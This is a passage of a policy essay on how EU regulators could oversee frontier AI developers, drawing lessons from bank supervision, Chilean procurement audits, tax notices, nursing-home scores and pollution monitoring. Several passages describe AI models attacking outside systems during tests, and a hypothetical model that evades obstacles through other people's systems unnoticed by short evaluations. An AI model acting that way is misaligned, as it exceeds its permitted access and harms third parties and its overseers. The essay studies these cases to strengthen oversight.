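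AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the benefits of signing the code as less administrative work and more legal certainty. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. The Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine, which could help a developer that kept most of them but might count against one that knowingly broke them.

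### An update that the rule could let through

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model that writes software, and outside evaluators have tested it for cyberattack risk. Four months later, the developer trains it further on long programming tasks so that it stops early less often. The new version scores 71% on a quick cybersecurity test, the same as the old one. The developer foresees no new kinds of attack and knows of no relevant difference between the versions. It declares the update similarly safe and doesn't bring the evaluators back.

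But as a side effect of the training, the new version now tries to get around anything that blocks it, sometimes through other people's systems. The quick test doesn't reveal this because its questions take only a few minutes each and present no obstacles. The third condition does cover tendencies, but only those the developer knows about or has reason to suspect. Outside evaluators might have noticed the change if they had given both versions a day-long task, but under the rule the developer no longer needs them.

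The rule works better for changes the developer makes on purpose. If the new version can also use a web browser, the developer knows about the difference and must consider whether it raises the risk. Gains in ability are harder to spot when the old version already scores close to 100% on a benchmark, because the score can barely rise.

Small gains might also accumulate. If each update could serve as the reference for the next, ten one-point gains would raise the score by ten points, though no single comparison would show more than one. To prevent this, the code requires newer reference models to have completed the full assessment, but its text is unclear on whether an update that skipped outside testing meets that requirement.

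The Office can check some of these claims with little effort. It can ask for a larger random sample of a model's answers, and it could choose at random which updates to question. The samples would help only if the developer had run the right test, so for the persistent model above, the Office would also need to ask for a longer test.

### The first binding requests

The Commission first used its power to demand information in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models.

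Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which can't be right if Borak had already reported them. It describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, including how developers guard models against physical, human and AI-related threats. The other concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. If Mondaq is right, the number of companies that had to answer questions about security is unknown and could be well below 30. Arab 48, however, says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security.

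At first the Commission did not name the developers that had received requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. In an interview that Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October, she said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code and briefed the Commission on their recent incidents, so a developer that does both can still receive a formal request.

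Security came first because the two companies' models had attacked outside systems during tests. At the end of July, officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* were already considering a more formal follow-up. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. Virkkunen said in October that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now.

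Starting with the incidents was reasonable because they had caused real harm and had shown that developers could be wrong about their own test environments. But as in California, following incidents means that failures nobody notices get little attention.

According to Arab 48, the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October. By early December 2026, no reply or finding was public, and no developer had publicly attributed a change in practice to the requests. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit outside evaluators, but they were also under pressure from the incidents and from American politicians, so the promise is weak evidence that the requests worked.

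The replies may also be honest but wrong, because a developer may not know about an open connection in its test environment. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, etailment reports. These will help it test models, but they would not reveal an open connection in a developer's environment.

### One theme for every developer

Asking every developer about the same subject makes their answers comparable. Suppose five developers describe how they check that their test environments are closed. Four look for open connections before every test, and the fifth looks once every three months. An examiner who read only the fifth developer's answer might find it acceptable. Comparison is especially useful under the code because the code often requires developers to match the state of the art, and the Office can hardly judge what that is without knowing what several developers do.

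A single theme also makes better use of specialists. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety. If they were divided evenly among the eight safety practices, five people would cover each practice across all developers. If the Office assigned 20 of them to security, the team could cover more of the skills needed and would use what it learned from each developer to decide what to ask the next.

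Companies that have had no incident also benefit, because they learn what the Office cares about and can fix problems before it examines them closely. If developers tend strongly to follow the Office's attention, a common theme could improve security even at those that never get a deep review.

Reviewing one practice at a time delays scrutiny of the others. If each review took six months, the Office would need four years to cover all eight practices, and developers would replace their models several times before it reached the last one. A developer that knows the order can also postpone work on practices due for later review, such as alignment testing, while its engineers prepare answers about security.

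Some flaws also involve more than one theme. If employees can use a research model that has excessive permissions, a reviewer of weight security might leave the problem for the later review of internal deployment, even though someone could already use the model to copy the weights.

Most of these drawbacks arise because the Office can carry out only a limited number of deep reviews. Written requests take less work, so the Office could use them to ask developers about the other seven practices while its specialists concentrate on security. It could also choose one of those seven practices at random for each developer and review it in depth. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion expects a fine of only a tenth of the maximum, or €60 million. If the review always finds a skipped practice, a one-in-seven chance of selection makes the expected penalty for skipping it about €8.6 million,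 enough to pay for a sizeable containment team.

Random selection is hard to justify under Article 92, which provides for an evaluation when information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. A developer could object that random selection meets neither condition. The Commission would have a stronger legal position if it chose the subject of a binding information request at random and evaluated the model only when the answers were inadequate. However, a developer that gave a convincing but mistaken account of its practices would then avoid an evaluation.

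## What more examiner hours changed at banks

The AI Office has not had its enforcement powers long enough to show whether close examination makes developers safer. American banks offer better evidence, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has data on how many hours its staff spend supervising each bank. Economists have used those data to compare banks that got more attention with similar banks that got less.

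Bank supervisors judge whether a bank's practices are adequate as well as whether they comply with the rules. They read internal documents, question managers and press the bank to change practices that no rule forbids. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (July 2026) that this work is necessary because a bank can obey the rules and still defeat their purpose. He gives the example of early international rules that required no capital against credit lines of up to a year, which led banks to make many of their credit lines last just under a year.

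Bank supervisors' usual tool is a "matter requiring attention", a written notice that a bank must fix a problem. The notice carries no immediate penalty, but if the bank ignores it, supervisors can lower its rating or take formal action.

### How supervisors divide their time

Larger and riskier banks get more examiner hours, and each of the eight largest has a dedicated team that monitors it continuously. Some state-chartered banks with less than $6 billion in assets can go 18 months between examinations instead of 12 if they have good ratings and enough capital, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026).

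Supervisors rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and in six areas: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash at short notice) and sensitivity to market risk. A bank rated 3 received 66% more hours than one rated 1, according to early estimates in *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

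When a bank gets a low rating in one area, supervisors expect a plan for improving it. Agency leaders also set priorities, such as a fast-growing type of loan, and examiners check how each bank handles them. In a horizontal review, supervisors examine one practice at several banks at once, much as the AI Office asked many developers about security. Examiners use their own judgement about what else to pursue.

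### Similar banks with different amounts of attention

Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with the rest would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using a bank's size rank within its Federal Reserve district. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, and examiners spend extra time on the largest banks in each, even after allowing for size, complexity and ratings. A bank with $40 billion in assets might be the largest in one district and only the sixth largest in another. It would get more attention in the first district because the other banks there are smaller, not because of its own condition.

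Hirtle and colleagues matched the top banks in each district with banks elsewhere that were not at the top but were similar in size, share of local deposits, organisational complexity, types of lending and other characteristics. They did not match on outcomes that supervision might itself change, because matching banks on their bad loans, for example, would hide any effect on bad loans.

The banks that got more attention had ratios of bad loans 15% to 25% lower than those of comparison banks. If 2% of a comparison bank's loans had gone bad, about 1.5% to 1.7% would have gone bad at its more closely supervised match. A 20% increase in supervisory hours went with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. The reduction in risk was greater during downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The safer banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

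This is good evidence that attention itself reduces risk, provided the top banks in a district don't differ from their matches in some other way. A region's leading bank might attract better managers, for example. Hirtle and colleagues checked for several such differences, including local economic conditions and the banks' recent performance, and their conclusions held. When the study came out, all three worked at the New York Fed, which supervises banks. The study also used confidential data that outsiders can't easily check.

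Their method doesn't show how supervision made the banks safer. They suggest that supervision may give a bank's risk managers more influence, push the bank to improve its data systems, or spread good practices from other banks. An AI regulator would want to know which of these mattered most, because spreading good practices requires a supervisor who sees many companies, while giving risk managers more influence could work at a single developer.

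### What happened at the banks that lost hours

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used the Federal Reserve's hours for all American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. In their model, a bank's chance of getting into distress depends on its own risk and on how intensively supervisors examine it:

*chance of distress = Φ((bank's own risk − impact of supervision × intensity of supervision) / spread of random shocks)*

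Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. Supervisors divide a fixed total of hours among banks to minimize the weighted sum of these probabilities, giving more weight to the banks they care about most. Eisenbach and colleagues use the hours and the outcomes to estimate how well supervision works and how much weight supervisors give each kind of bank.

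To separate the effect of the hours from the reasons for them, they use three sources of variation:

- Other banks in the same district sometimes need more attention, which leaves less for the bank in question.
- The largest banks in a district get extra attention, as Hirtle and colleagues found.
- Some smaller banks in good standing have an examination only every other year, so their hours rise and fall on a schedule set in advance.

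All three gave consistent results. On average, doubling the hours spent on a bank cut its chance of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 5.3%. For the riskiest banks, the reduction was 8 points. "Severe stress" means failure or a failing rating. Supervisors assign the ratings, so extra hours might have changed their opinion of a bank more than its actual condition. But the effects were similarly large for failure alone and for very low returns, which don't depend on anyone's opinion.

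Supervisors spent more than three times as many hours on the riskiest banks as on the safest. Even so, Eisenbach and colleagues found that supervisors gave risky banks less weight than safe ones, which weakened their response to risk by about 30%. Supervisors may do this because they overestimate the tiny chance that a safe bank will fail.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by roughly 50% and cut the share of hours spent on smaller banks roughly in half. Smaller banks therefore got about a quarter fewer hours, since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that risk fell at the large banks but rose by more at the small ones, so average risk across all banks went up.

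This may still have been a good trade. Suppose 10 large banks and 90 small ones each have a 5% chance of failing. Moving hours to the large banks lowers their chance to 3% and raises the small banks' to 5.5%, so the average rises to 5.25%. But if a large bank's failure does 50 times as much damage as a small one's, the expected damage falls by about a third. Eisenbach and colleagues don't say which result society should prefer.

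The argument for concentrating on large firms is weaker for AI developers if a small developer can build a model as dangerous as a large rival's. A regulator that moved examiner hours to the largest developers might then raise average risk without lowering expected damage enough to compensate.

Supervisors also had too few hours during the crisis. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress would have been about 10% lower during and just after the crisis if the Federal Reserve had entered it with the staff it had in 2014. Liberty Street Economics reports that when banks in a district got into trouble, supervisors took hours from small banks and left the attention to large banks unchanged.

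### Comparing banks is not comparing practices

Both studies compare banks with each other rather than practices within one bank, so they can't show whether examiners should spend another week on a bank's loans or on its liquidity. An AI examiner faces the same kind of choice between weight security and containment. The studies also don't test whether examining one practice closely draws a bank's effort away from another, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of competing tasks predicts.

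There is slight evidence that more examiner hours didn't lead banks to neglect other important work. With more hours, the banks studied by Hirtle and colleagues had fewer bad loans and less volatile earnings and market returns, and their profits did not suffer. Banks that had neglected other important work might have done worse on at least one of these measures. But neglecting a computer-security team, for example, might not affect any of them for years.

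In one natural experiment, a supervisory office moved and many of its staff unexpectedly quit, so the banks it supervised got less attention. Tarullo cites the resulting study as evidence that on-site examination makes supervision more effective. This supports reviewing a firm in depth, but it doesn't help an examiner choose which practice to review that way.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with capital well above the legal minimum. Tarullo uses the Federal Reserve's own review, a report by its Inspector General, and supervisory documents released afterwards to reconstruct how the bank was supervised.

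The bank had quadrupled in size in a few years, mostly by serving start-ups and technology companies. Its deposits were 94% uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term government-backed bonds with an average duration of 6.2 years, which would lose roughly 6% of their value for each percentage point that yields rose.

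Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The rules let the bank leave most of the resulting losses on its bonds out of its capital unless it sold them. At the end of the year it reported $15 billion in equity, but at market prices the figure would have been minus $3 billion. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

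Stricter rules applied to the bank as it grew, but they took effect late. It passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, and from July 2022 it had to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals projected by its own model. The standardised version of that rule didn't apply until December 2022, three months before the bank failed. The Inspector General also found that the bank's supervisors lacked expertise when it was smaller but growing fast. The same could happen with AI developers under the FRONTIER Act, whose tiers depend on revenue and spending over the past three years.

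The supervisors missed some problems and failed to act on others:

| Problem | What supervisors did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term bonds were losing value | Apparently took comfort from the bonds' low risk of default | Misjudged the risk |
| Depositors were concentrated in one industry | Left no evidence that they saw the danger | Looked in the wrong place or missed the risk |
| The bank was running short of liquidity | Studied how it managed liquidity more than how much it had | Looked at the wrong thing |
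| The bank failed its own liquidity test in July 2022 | Apparently accepted that the shortfall was only "operational" | Failed to act |
| The bank changed its models' assumptions when the results were bad | Took no quick or tough action | Failed to act |
| A model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington flagged a liquidity concern | Did not follow it up | Failed to act |

More hours might have helped with the first three problems, but only if the examiners had known what to look for. The last three required somebody to make the bank change or investigate a warning. Another deep review would have added little if supervisors had treated its findings the same way.

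Tarullo says the records don't show how far the delays came from examiners being too patient and how far from their superiors being too slow or demanding. The Inspector General's report suggests that leaders had made formal enforcement harder to start. At Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, part of the problem was that its federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), had struggled to fill the team assigned to the bank.

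One failure is weak evidence about supervision in general, because reviews rarely cover the banks that supervisors saved, and hindsight makes missed warnings look obvious. But the documents still provide more evidence than the collapse alone.

Tarullo also thinks supervisors have poor incentives. As leaders add priorities to an examiner's list, examiners come to treat it as a checklist. Completing it shows that they did what their leaders asked, which gives them some protection if the bank later fails, but they risk a reprimand if they neglect it to pursue an unlisted danger. Supervisors told Tarullo that a bank failure seems remote, whereas the career damage from ignoring their leaders' priorities is immediate. A fixed examination plan for AI developers could also discourage examiners from pursuing unlisted dangers, even if every item on it deserved attention.

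### The Federal Reserve turns away from process

In 2025, under Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve began telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, set out the policy in an April memo to staff:

- Examiners should not give excessive attention to processes and documentation that pose no material risk.
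- A notice about a bank's soundness requires "a significant probability of significant harm" to its finances, or significant harm that has already happened. Lesser problems get a non-binding observation.
- Examiners should normally rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem.
- At the larger banks, a horizontal review needs a senior official to decide that its benefits outweigh its costs.
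- A bank that finds its own flaw and promptly starts fixing it will usually get an observation instead of a formal notice.

The two other federal bank regulators have put a similar focus on financial risk into a binding rule. It took effect on 2 November, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs* (2026).

Silicon Valley Bank is the best argument for this change. Its supervisors examined how it managed liquidity while its actual position got worse, so looking more closely at the numbers might have helped. The Federal Reserve (2025) described the principles as a more effective way to promote safety. Tarullo agrees that supervisors sometimes issue notices over trivial matters or insist that every bank copy the same "best practice". Treating self-reported flaws more lightly also makes sense because it should encourage banks to report them,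 just as polluters report more accidental failures when the fine for reporting is low.

But Tarullo calls the exclusive focus on material financial risk "badly misguided". Problems with processes can appear long before financial losses. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, rewrote its models' assumptions to get better results while its reported capital still looked healthy. A higher bar for formal notices also makes it harder to act on early warnings, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were already too slow.

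Tarullo cites a plan to cut the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff by 30%. The two studies of examiner hours suggest that such a cut would raise risk unless the new priorities make each remaining hour much more useful. It may take years to find out, because weak risk controls often do no visible damage until the economy weakens.

Bowman has also tried to speed up decisions. In October she announced that five regional leaders would take charge of supervision instead of the 12 districts (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure*, 2026). A preliminary outside review of the Silicon Valley Bank case had raised concerns about accountability, and Bowman said that too many committees had delayed action and obscured who was responsible. The new structure addresses the failures to act more directly than the change in priorities. It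 might also even out staffing, since Eisenbach and colleagues found that hours were scarcer in some districts than in others and that this raised average risk.

An AI regulator should be careful about copying the focus on material harm. Suppose an examiner finds that a developer checks its test environments for open connections every three months, and no model has escaped. Under a similar standard, the examiner would have to show a significant probability of significant harm before demanding more frequent checks. Banks have decades of loss data to support such estimates, but nobody has comparable data for many of the dangers AI developers guard against, so the examiner might have to wait for an incident.

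### Supervising AI developers as banks

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that public officials, like bank supervisors, be able to demand private information at any time and use their judgement about what to do with it. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer accepted supervision.

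Supervisors would start with regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more detail on anything that worried them, interview staff and sit in on internal meetings. At first, they might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious dangers, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

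Wills thinks supervision suits AI because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors could learn about a model while only the company's staff were using it. They could also intervene lightly now and more firmly later. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the proposal, he says governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal matters enough to justify the risks of official discretion. He argues that frontier AI meets both conditions.

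Continuous supervision would also change how examiners divide their time. An annual auditor has to decide in advance how many weeks to spend on containment, but a supervisor who follows a developer all year could read short reports on all eight practices and move people to containment as soon as something in the containment report looked wrong. This would work only if the supervisor kept some examiner hours free, which the Federal Reserve struggled to do in 2008.

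Wills acknowledges that supervisors could become too deferential to the companies they oversee, especially when those companies pay far more than the government does. Tarullo doubts that supervisors go easy on banks to get jobs there, since banks have good reason to hire rigorous people. He thinks political pressure matters more. In 2006, regulators proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans. Supervisors of AI developers could face similar pressure during a boom, when the drawbacks of delaying a model are obvious and the harm a delay might prevent is uncertain.

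Discretion also makes it harder for companies to know what the law requires, and officials could use it arbitrarily. Wills treats flexibility as an advantage because supervisors can do more when risks grow, but leaders can just as easily tell them to do less. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation" because the written rules stay the same and outsiders can't see how much less the examiners are checking. A developer will complain if its supervisor is too strict, but the public may not learn that the supervisor was too lenient until something goes wrong. Publishing how many hours supervisors spend on each practice would make unannounced cuts in scrutiny easier to spot, and a delay before publication would keep developers from planning around the figures.

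Wills also warns that supervisors who hold a developer's secrets become a target for hackers, and that their duties may keep expanding until they lose sight of the worst risks, a concern similar to Tarullo's complaint about checklists.

Continuous supervision is more practical when there are only a few frontier developers. Assigning a team of 15 to each of six developers would take 90 people, far fewer than a central bank employs to supervise banks, but a large share of the few hundred people worldwide who evaluate frontier AI safety full time. The closest existing model is the Federal Reserve's programme for the eight largest banks. Its teams meet in committees where supervisors can raise a concern informally before they have to defend it to their superiors. Tarullo thinks this helps them notice new dangers, though staff have told him that the programme had become somewhat rigid.

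With so few AI developers, it would be hard to tell whether supervision works. Hirtle and colleagues could compare similar banks because the United States has so many of them, but nobody could match six frontier developers with six similar companies that got less attention. A regulator could still vary which practice it reviews in depth at each developer and compare the results over several years. This would also begin to provide the evidence about specific practices that is missing from the bank studies.

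## Chilean procurement audits and other tests of uneven checking

A Chilean hospital that needs new beds can hold a public auction or, if it gives a permitted reason, contract directly with a supplier it chooses. Government auditors check auctions much more closely than direct contracts. The bank studies left open whether people move to the activities that examiners check less closely within the same organisation. Using Chile's purchasing records, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) found in *Distortion by Audit* that they do.

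### Two ways to buy the same thing

In an auction, the buyer publishes its criteria in advance, any qualified firm can bid, and losing bidders can complain if something looks wrong. In a direct contract, the buyer picks the supplier, usually needs only one quote, and gives one of 21 permitted reasons, such as an emergency or the lack of any other supplier.

In 2011 and 2012, auctions accounted for 64% of spending on the national purchasing platform and direct contracts for 18%. Most of the rest went through standing agreements for routine goods such as office supplies. The government had been pressing officials to hold more auctions because open competition makes favouritism harder.

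The Comptroller, Chile's national audit agency, checks whether purchases follow the rules. An audit lasts about two months and usually covers contracts completed in the previous three years. Auditors work from a list of 95 checks, of which 53 deal mainly with auctions and only four to seven with direct contracts, depending on the size of the purchase. Others, such as whether the goods arrived on time, apply to both. Auctions have more checks because they have more steps, which give officials more chances to make a mistake that an auditor can find.

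### The effect of an audit on later purchases

The Comptroller audits large and risky bodies more often, so simply comparing audited and unaudited bodies would be misleading. The Comptroller gave each medium-risk body an "importance score", based partly on its budget and staff numbers, and divided the range of scores into three equal parts. Gerardino and colleagues compared bodies just above a cutoff with those just below it, which were otherwise similar but less likely to be audited. The bodies didn't know the score existed, so they couldn't adjust their figures to stay below a cutoff.

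Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points. Among bodies just above it, the share of spending that went through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and the share that went through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher.

Those figures understate the effect of an audit, because the cutoff did not change whether most bodies were audited. Scaling them up to account for this suggests that an audit moved 38 to 49 percentage points of spending away from auctions. The direction of the shift is much better established than its size. Gerardino and colleagues warn against relying on the scaled estimate because the cutoff changed the audit rate too little to make it precise.

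Officials justified more than half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies. Emergency contracts made up about 1% of spending at bodies just below the cutoff, and 4 to 5 percentage points more just above it. An auditor can rarely disprove a claimed emergency afterwards, since almost any purchase becomes urgent if the buyer waits long enough. The shift came mostly from contracts of above-average size, so officials were avoiding auctions for more than trivial purchases.

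Competition fell, with the share of spending that attracted more than three competitors dropping by 5 to 8 percentage points. Large firms, firms from other regions and firms that had not sold to the same body before became less likely to win contracts. Prices rose by 10% to 15% for some products, but this evidence is thin. Only about 2% of purchases by value had units clear enough to compare, and the estimate covers only the part of that group in which buyers had moved away from auctions most. Direct contracts aren't always worse than auctions, since studies elsewhere have found that officials with more discretion sometimes get better prices and quality.

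### Why officials avoided auctions

Ordinary audit reports listed the infractions but not every check behind them. The Comptroller therefore carried out extra audits in 2015 at 18 randomly chosen bodies and recorded each check on 105 contracts:

| Average per contract | Auction | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 24% | 12% |

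Auditors made more checks on auctions but found about one infraction for every 11 checks under either procedure, so there is no sign that officials ran auctions more carelessly. The gap in checks hardly changed when Gerardino and colleagues allowed for the size and type of purchase. About 90% of the extra checks concerned the choice of supplier, the stage at which the two procedures differ most.

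Formal penalties were rare, so the researchers asked procurement officers what they feared. Of the 213 who answered in 2021, 66% thought a reprimand very likely after an infraction and 45% expected damage to their careers. Fewer than 20% thought dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties very likely, but 73% considered the consequences at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. The survey took place a decade after the audits in the main study and only 27% of those invited replied, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the kinds of consequence officers named. A reprimand can change an employee's choices even when the fine is too small to matter to the employer. Safety engineers may likewise change their choices if their mistakes could appear in an audit report.

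Three other explanations fit the evidence less well:

- Officials might have relaxed because they expected no audit the following year. But bodies above the cutoff were no less likely to be audited again, and only 4% of the officers surveyed thought that contracts made during an audit year were safer from later scrutiny for that reason.
- The audits might have left too little time for auctions. The median officer spent five hours on an audit, and fewer than 4% said that audit work had ever caused a delay that led to an emergency contract.
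- Audited bodies might have started buying things that suit direct contracts. But the shift was just as large when the researchers compared spending on the same products, and total spending did not change.

The most likely remaining explanation is that officials learned during the audit where the auditors looked, and then changed what they did. There was no gap between the two groups before the audit year. One opened during that year and shrank by about half the next year.

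The decline counts slightly against this explanation, since officials are unlikely to forget such a useful lesson so quickly. But many bodies below the cutoff were audited the following year, and 80% of the officers surveyed said they learned about audits from other public bodies. The gap could therefore have narrowed because the comparison bodies had also started avoiding auctions. Staff turnover and an expectation that the Comptroller would revise its checklist may also have contributed.

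An auditor could remove the incentive by checking only 19 of the 51 auction steps, chosen at random. At one infraction per 11 checks, an auction would then lead to about 1.7 recorded infractions, roughly the same as a direct contract. But the auditor would miss almost three infractions per auction. The auditor could instead examine direct contracts more closely, especially whether each emergency was real. After the study, the Comptroller moved in this direction by making audits more likely where officials used direct contracts.

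Similarly, close review of full releases gives AI developers a reason to present more of their work as minor updates. Under the EU code, these updates can avoid outside testing if the developer declares them "similarly safe or safer". Applying the remedy from Chile, regulators would spend some of their review time checking these declarations, just as auditors should check whether a claimed emergency was real.

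### Offsetting a correction with a line nobody can check

The Chilean officials changed how they bought things, but a firm judged only on its documents may be able to change only the documents.

Ecuador's tax authority could estimate a firm's revenue by adding up what its customers reported paying, but it had far less information about the firm's costs. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 notices to firms whose tax returns reported less revenue than this estimate, asking them to correct the returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compares the returns before and after the notices.

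Depending on the year, only 11% to 19% of the firms filed a corrected return. When the notice stated the missing amount, firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each missing dollar. But for every dollar of revenue that firms added, they also added 96 cents of costs. At these rates, a firm that had left out $64,800, the gap in the sample notice, would add about $60,000 in revenue but only about $2,400 in taxable profit. Firms most often reported the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify.

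The study had no comparison group, but firms that got no notice hardly ever amended old returns, so the notices almost certainly caused the changes. It is less clear whether the added costs were false. Some may have been real, because a firm that wants to look small has a reason to hide both revenue and costs. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest mistakes explain most of the pattern, since 28% of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue at all.

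In the first round, the notices didn't say how much revenue was missing, and firms that made a correction added only 36 cents per missing dollar. So firms admitted about as much as the authority had shown it knew, and less when they had to guess how much it knew.

A light review of an AI developer has the same weakness. Suppose a reviewer points out that the developer's framework limits access to model weights to 50 people, but its staff list shows 200 with access. The developer could correct the number and add an exception for "operational needs" on another page. Both changes would be legal, but the weights would be no safer. Rewriting a document is much less likely to satisfy a deep reviewer who tries to reach the weights from an unauthorised account.

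The Ecuadorian result probably overstates how easily a developer could get away with this. Firms there faced little risk of prosecution for ignoring an emailed notice, whereas the European Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer to a binding request. Reviewers also have only a few frameworks to read and can compare each new version line by line with the last.

### When unreported work gets better or worse

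American nursing homes offer a test of how uneven checking affects the work itself. In April 2002, the federal government began publishing simple quality scores for homes in six states, covering matters such as the share of residents confined to bed. It extended the scheme to the whole country that November. Inspectors still checked about 190 aspects of each home, but families found the resulting lists of violations hard to compare.

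Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the published measures and got worse on others. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut spending on staff or other resources that affect quality, so they had probably moved effort from one kind of work to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this shift when tasks compete for time.

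Lu's companion study, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, compares 5,434 homes in the six pilot states and elsewhere, before and after April 2002. The share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.6%. Fewer residents were confined to bed. Three other published measures showed no clear change, possibly because some are very hard to improve. Meanwhile, inspectors recorded an average of 1.2 more violations per visit.

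Quality of life and the running of the home got worse, while unreported aspects of residents' care stayed about the same. Lu tentatively suggests that unreported care did not get worse because it involves some of the same work as the published measures. For instance, a nurse who helps residents get out of bed more often might notice other health problems, but this work gives her no reason to notice that the home's paperwork is out of date.

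This explanation comes from the pattern of results, not from watching nurses at work, and the study covers only the first few months. It also can't show whether residents were better off overall. If the published measures mattered most to residents' health, homes may have been right to concentrate on them.

Once the scores came out, nonprofit homes shifted effort away from unreported work about as much as for-profit homes did, even though they had fewer violations to begin with and so may well have provided better care. A regulator shouldn't assume that a sincere public mission would keep an AI developer from doing the same.

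### Checks that people can see coming

Some checks happen only at certain times. For years, many American air-quality monitors ran only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the other five days.

Near air monitors that ran one day in six, pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap disappeared when one of these monitors closed, and there was none near monitors that ran daily, so weather or weekly traffic is an unlikely cause. The gap was more than 7% in counties whose recent pollution was close to the legal limit, but almost zero when the same counties had recently had clean air.

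Local governments seem to have taken part. A county that breaks the limit faces tighter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. On days when the monitors were running, officials across 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less.

Zou finds that polluters cut back on monitored days without shifting the pollution to other days, so people breathed slightly cleaner air one day in six. The main harm was that the regulator's readings understated pollution. With a 7% gap between monitored and unmonitored days, the average reading would be about 6% below the true average. If that gap persisted and was the same at ground level, a county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre would record about 14.6 and appear to meet the limit of 15.

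A developer that behaves better only during a review would mislead a regulator in the same way, but with less benefit to the public. Pollution does harm in proportion to its amount, so even one cleaner day reduces the harm. Better security during a review does little to protect a developer's model weights, because a thief can wait until the inspectors leave.

Monitoring every day would have been affordable. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a daily monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six. An automatic log of outgoing network connections resembles a daily monitor more than any visit by auditors does. It probably costs little more to run all year than for one week, though somebody still has to check that it covers every connection.

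*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that nursing homes also responded strongly to a central inspection on several core aspects of quality, but that nearly all of these responses disappeared as soon as it ended. The inspection ratings still predicted which homes were better than others, though they were unlikely to show how good any home normally was. A ranking may be enough for a family choosing between two homes, but it is less useful to an AI regulator, which needs to know whether a model's weights are safe and gains little from learning which of six developers guards them best.

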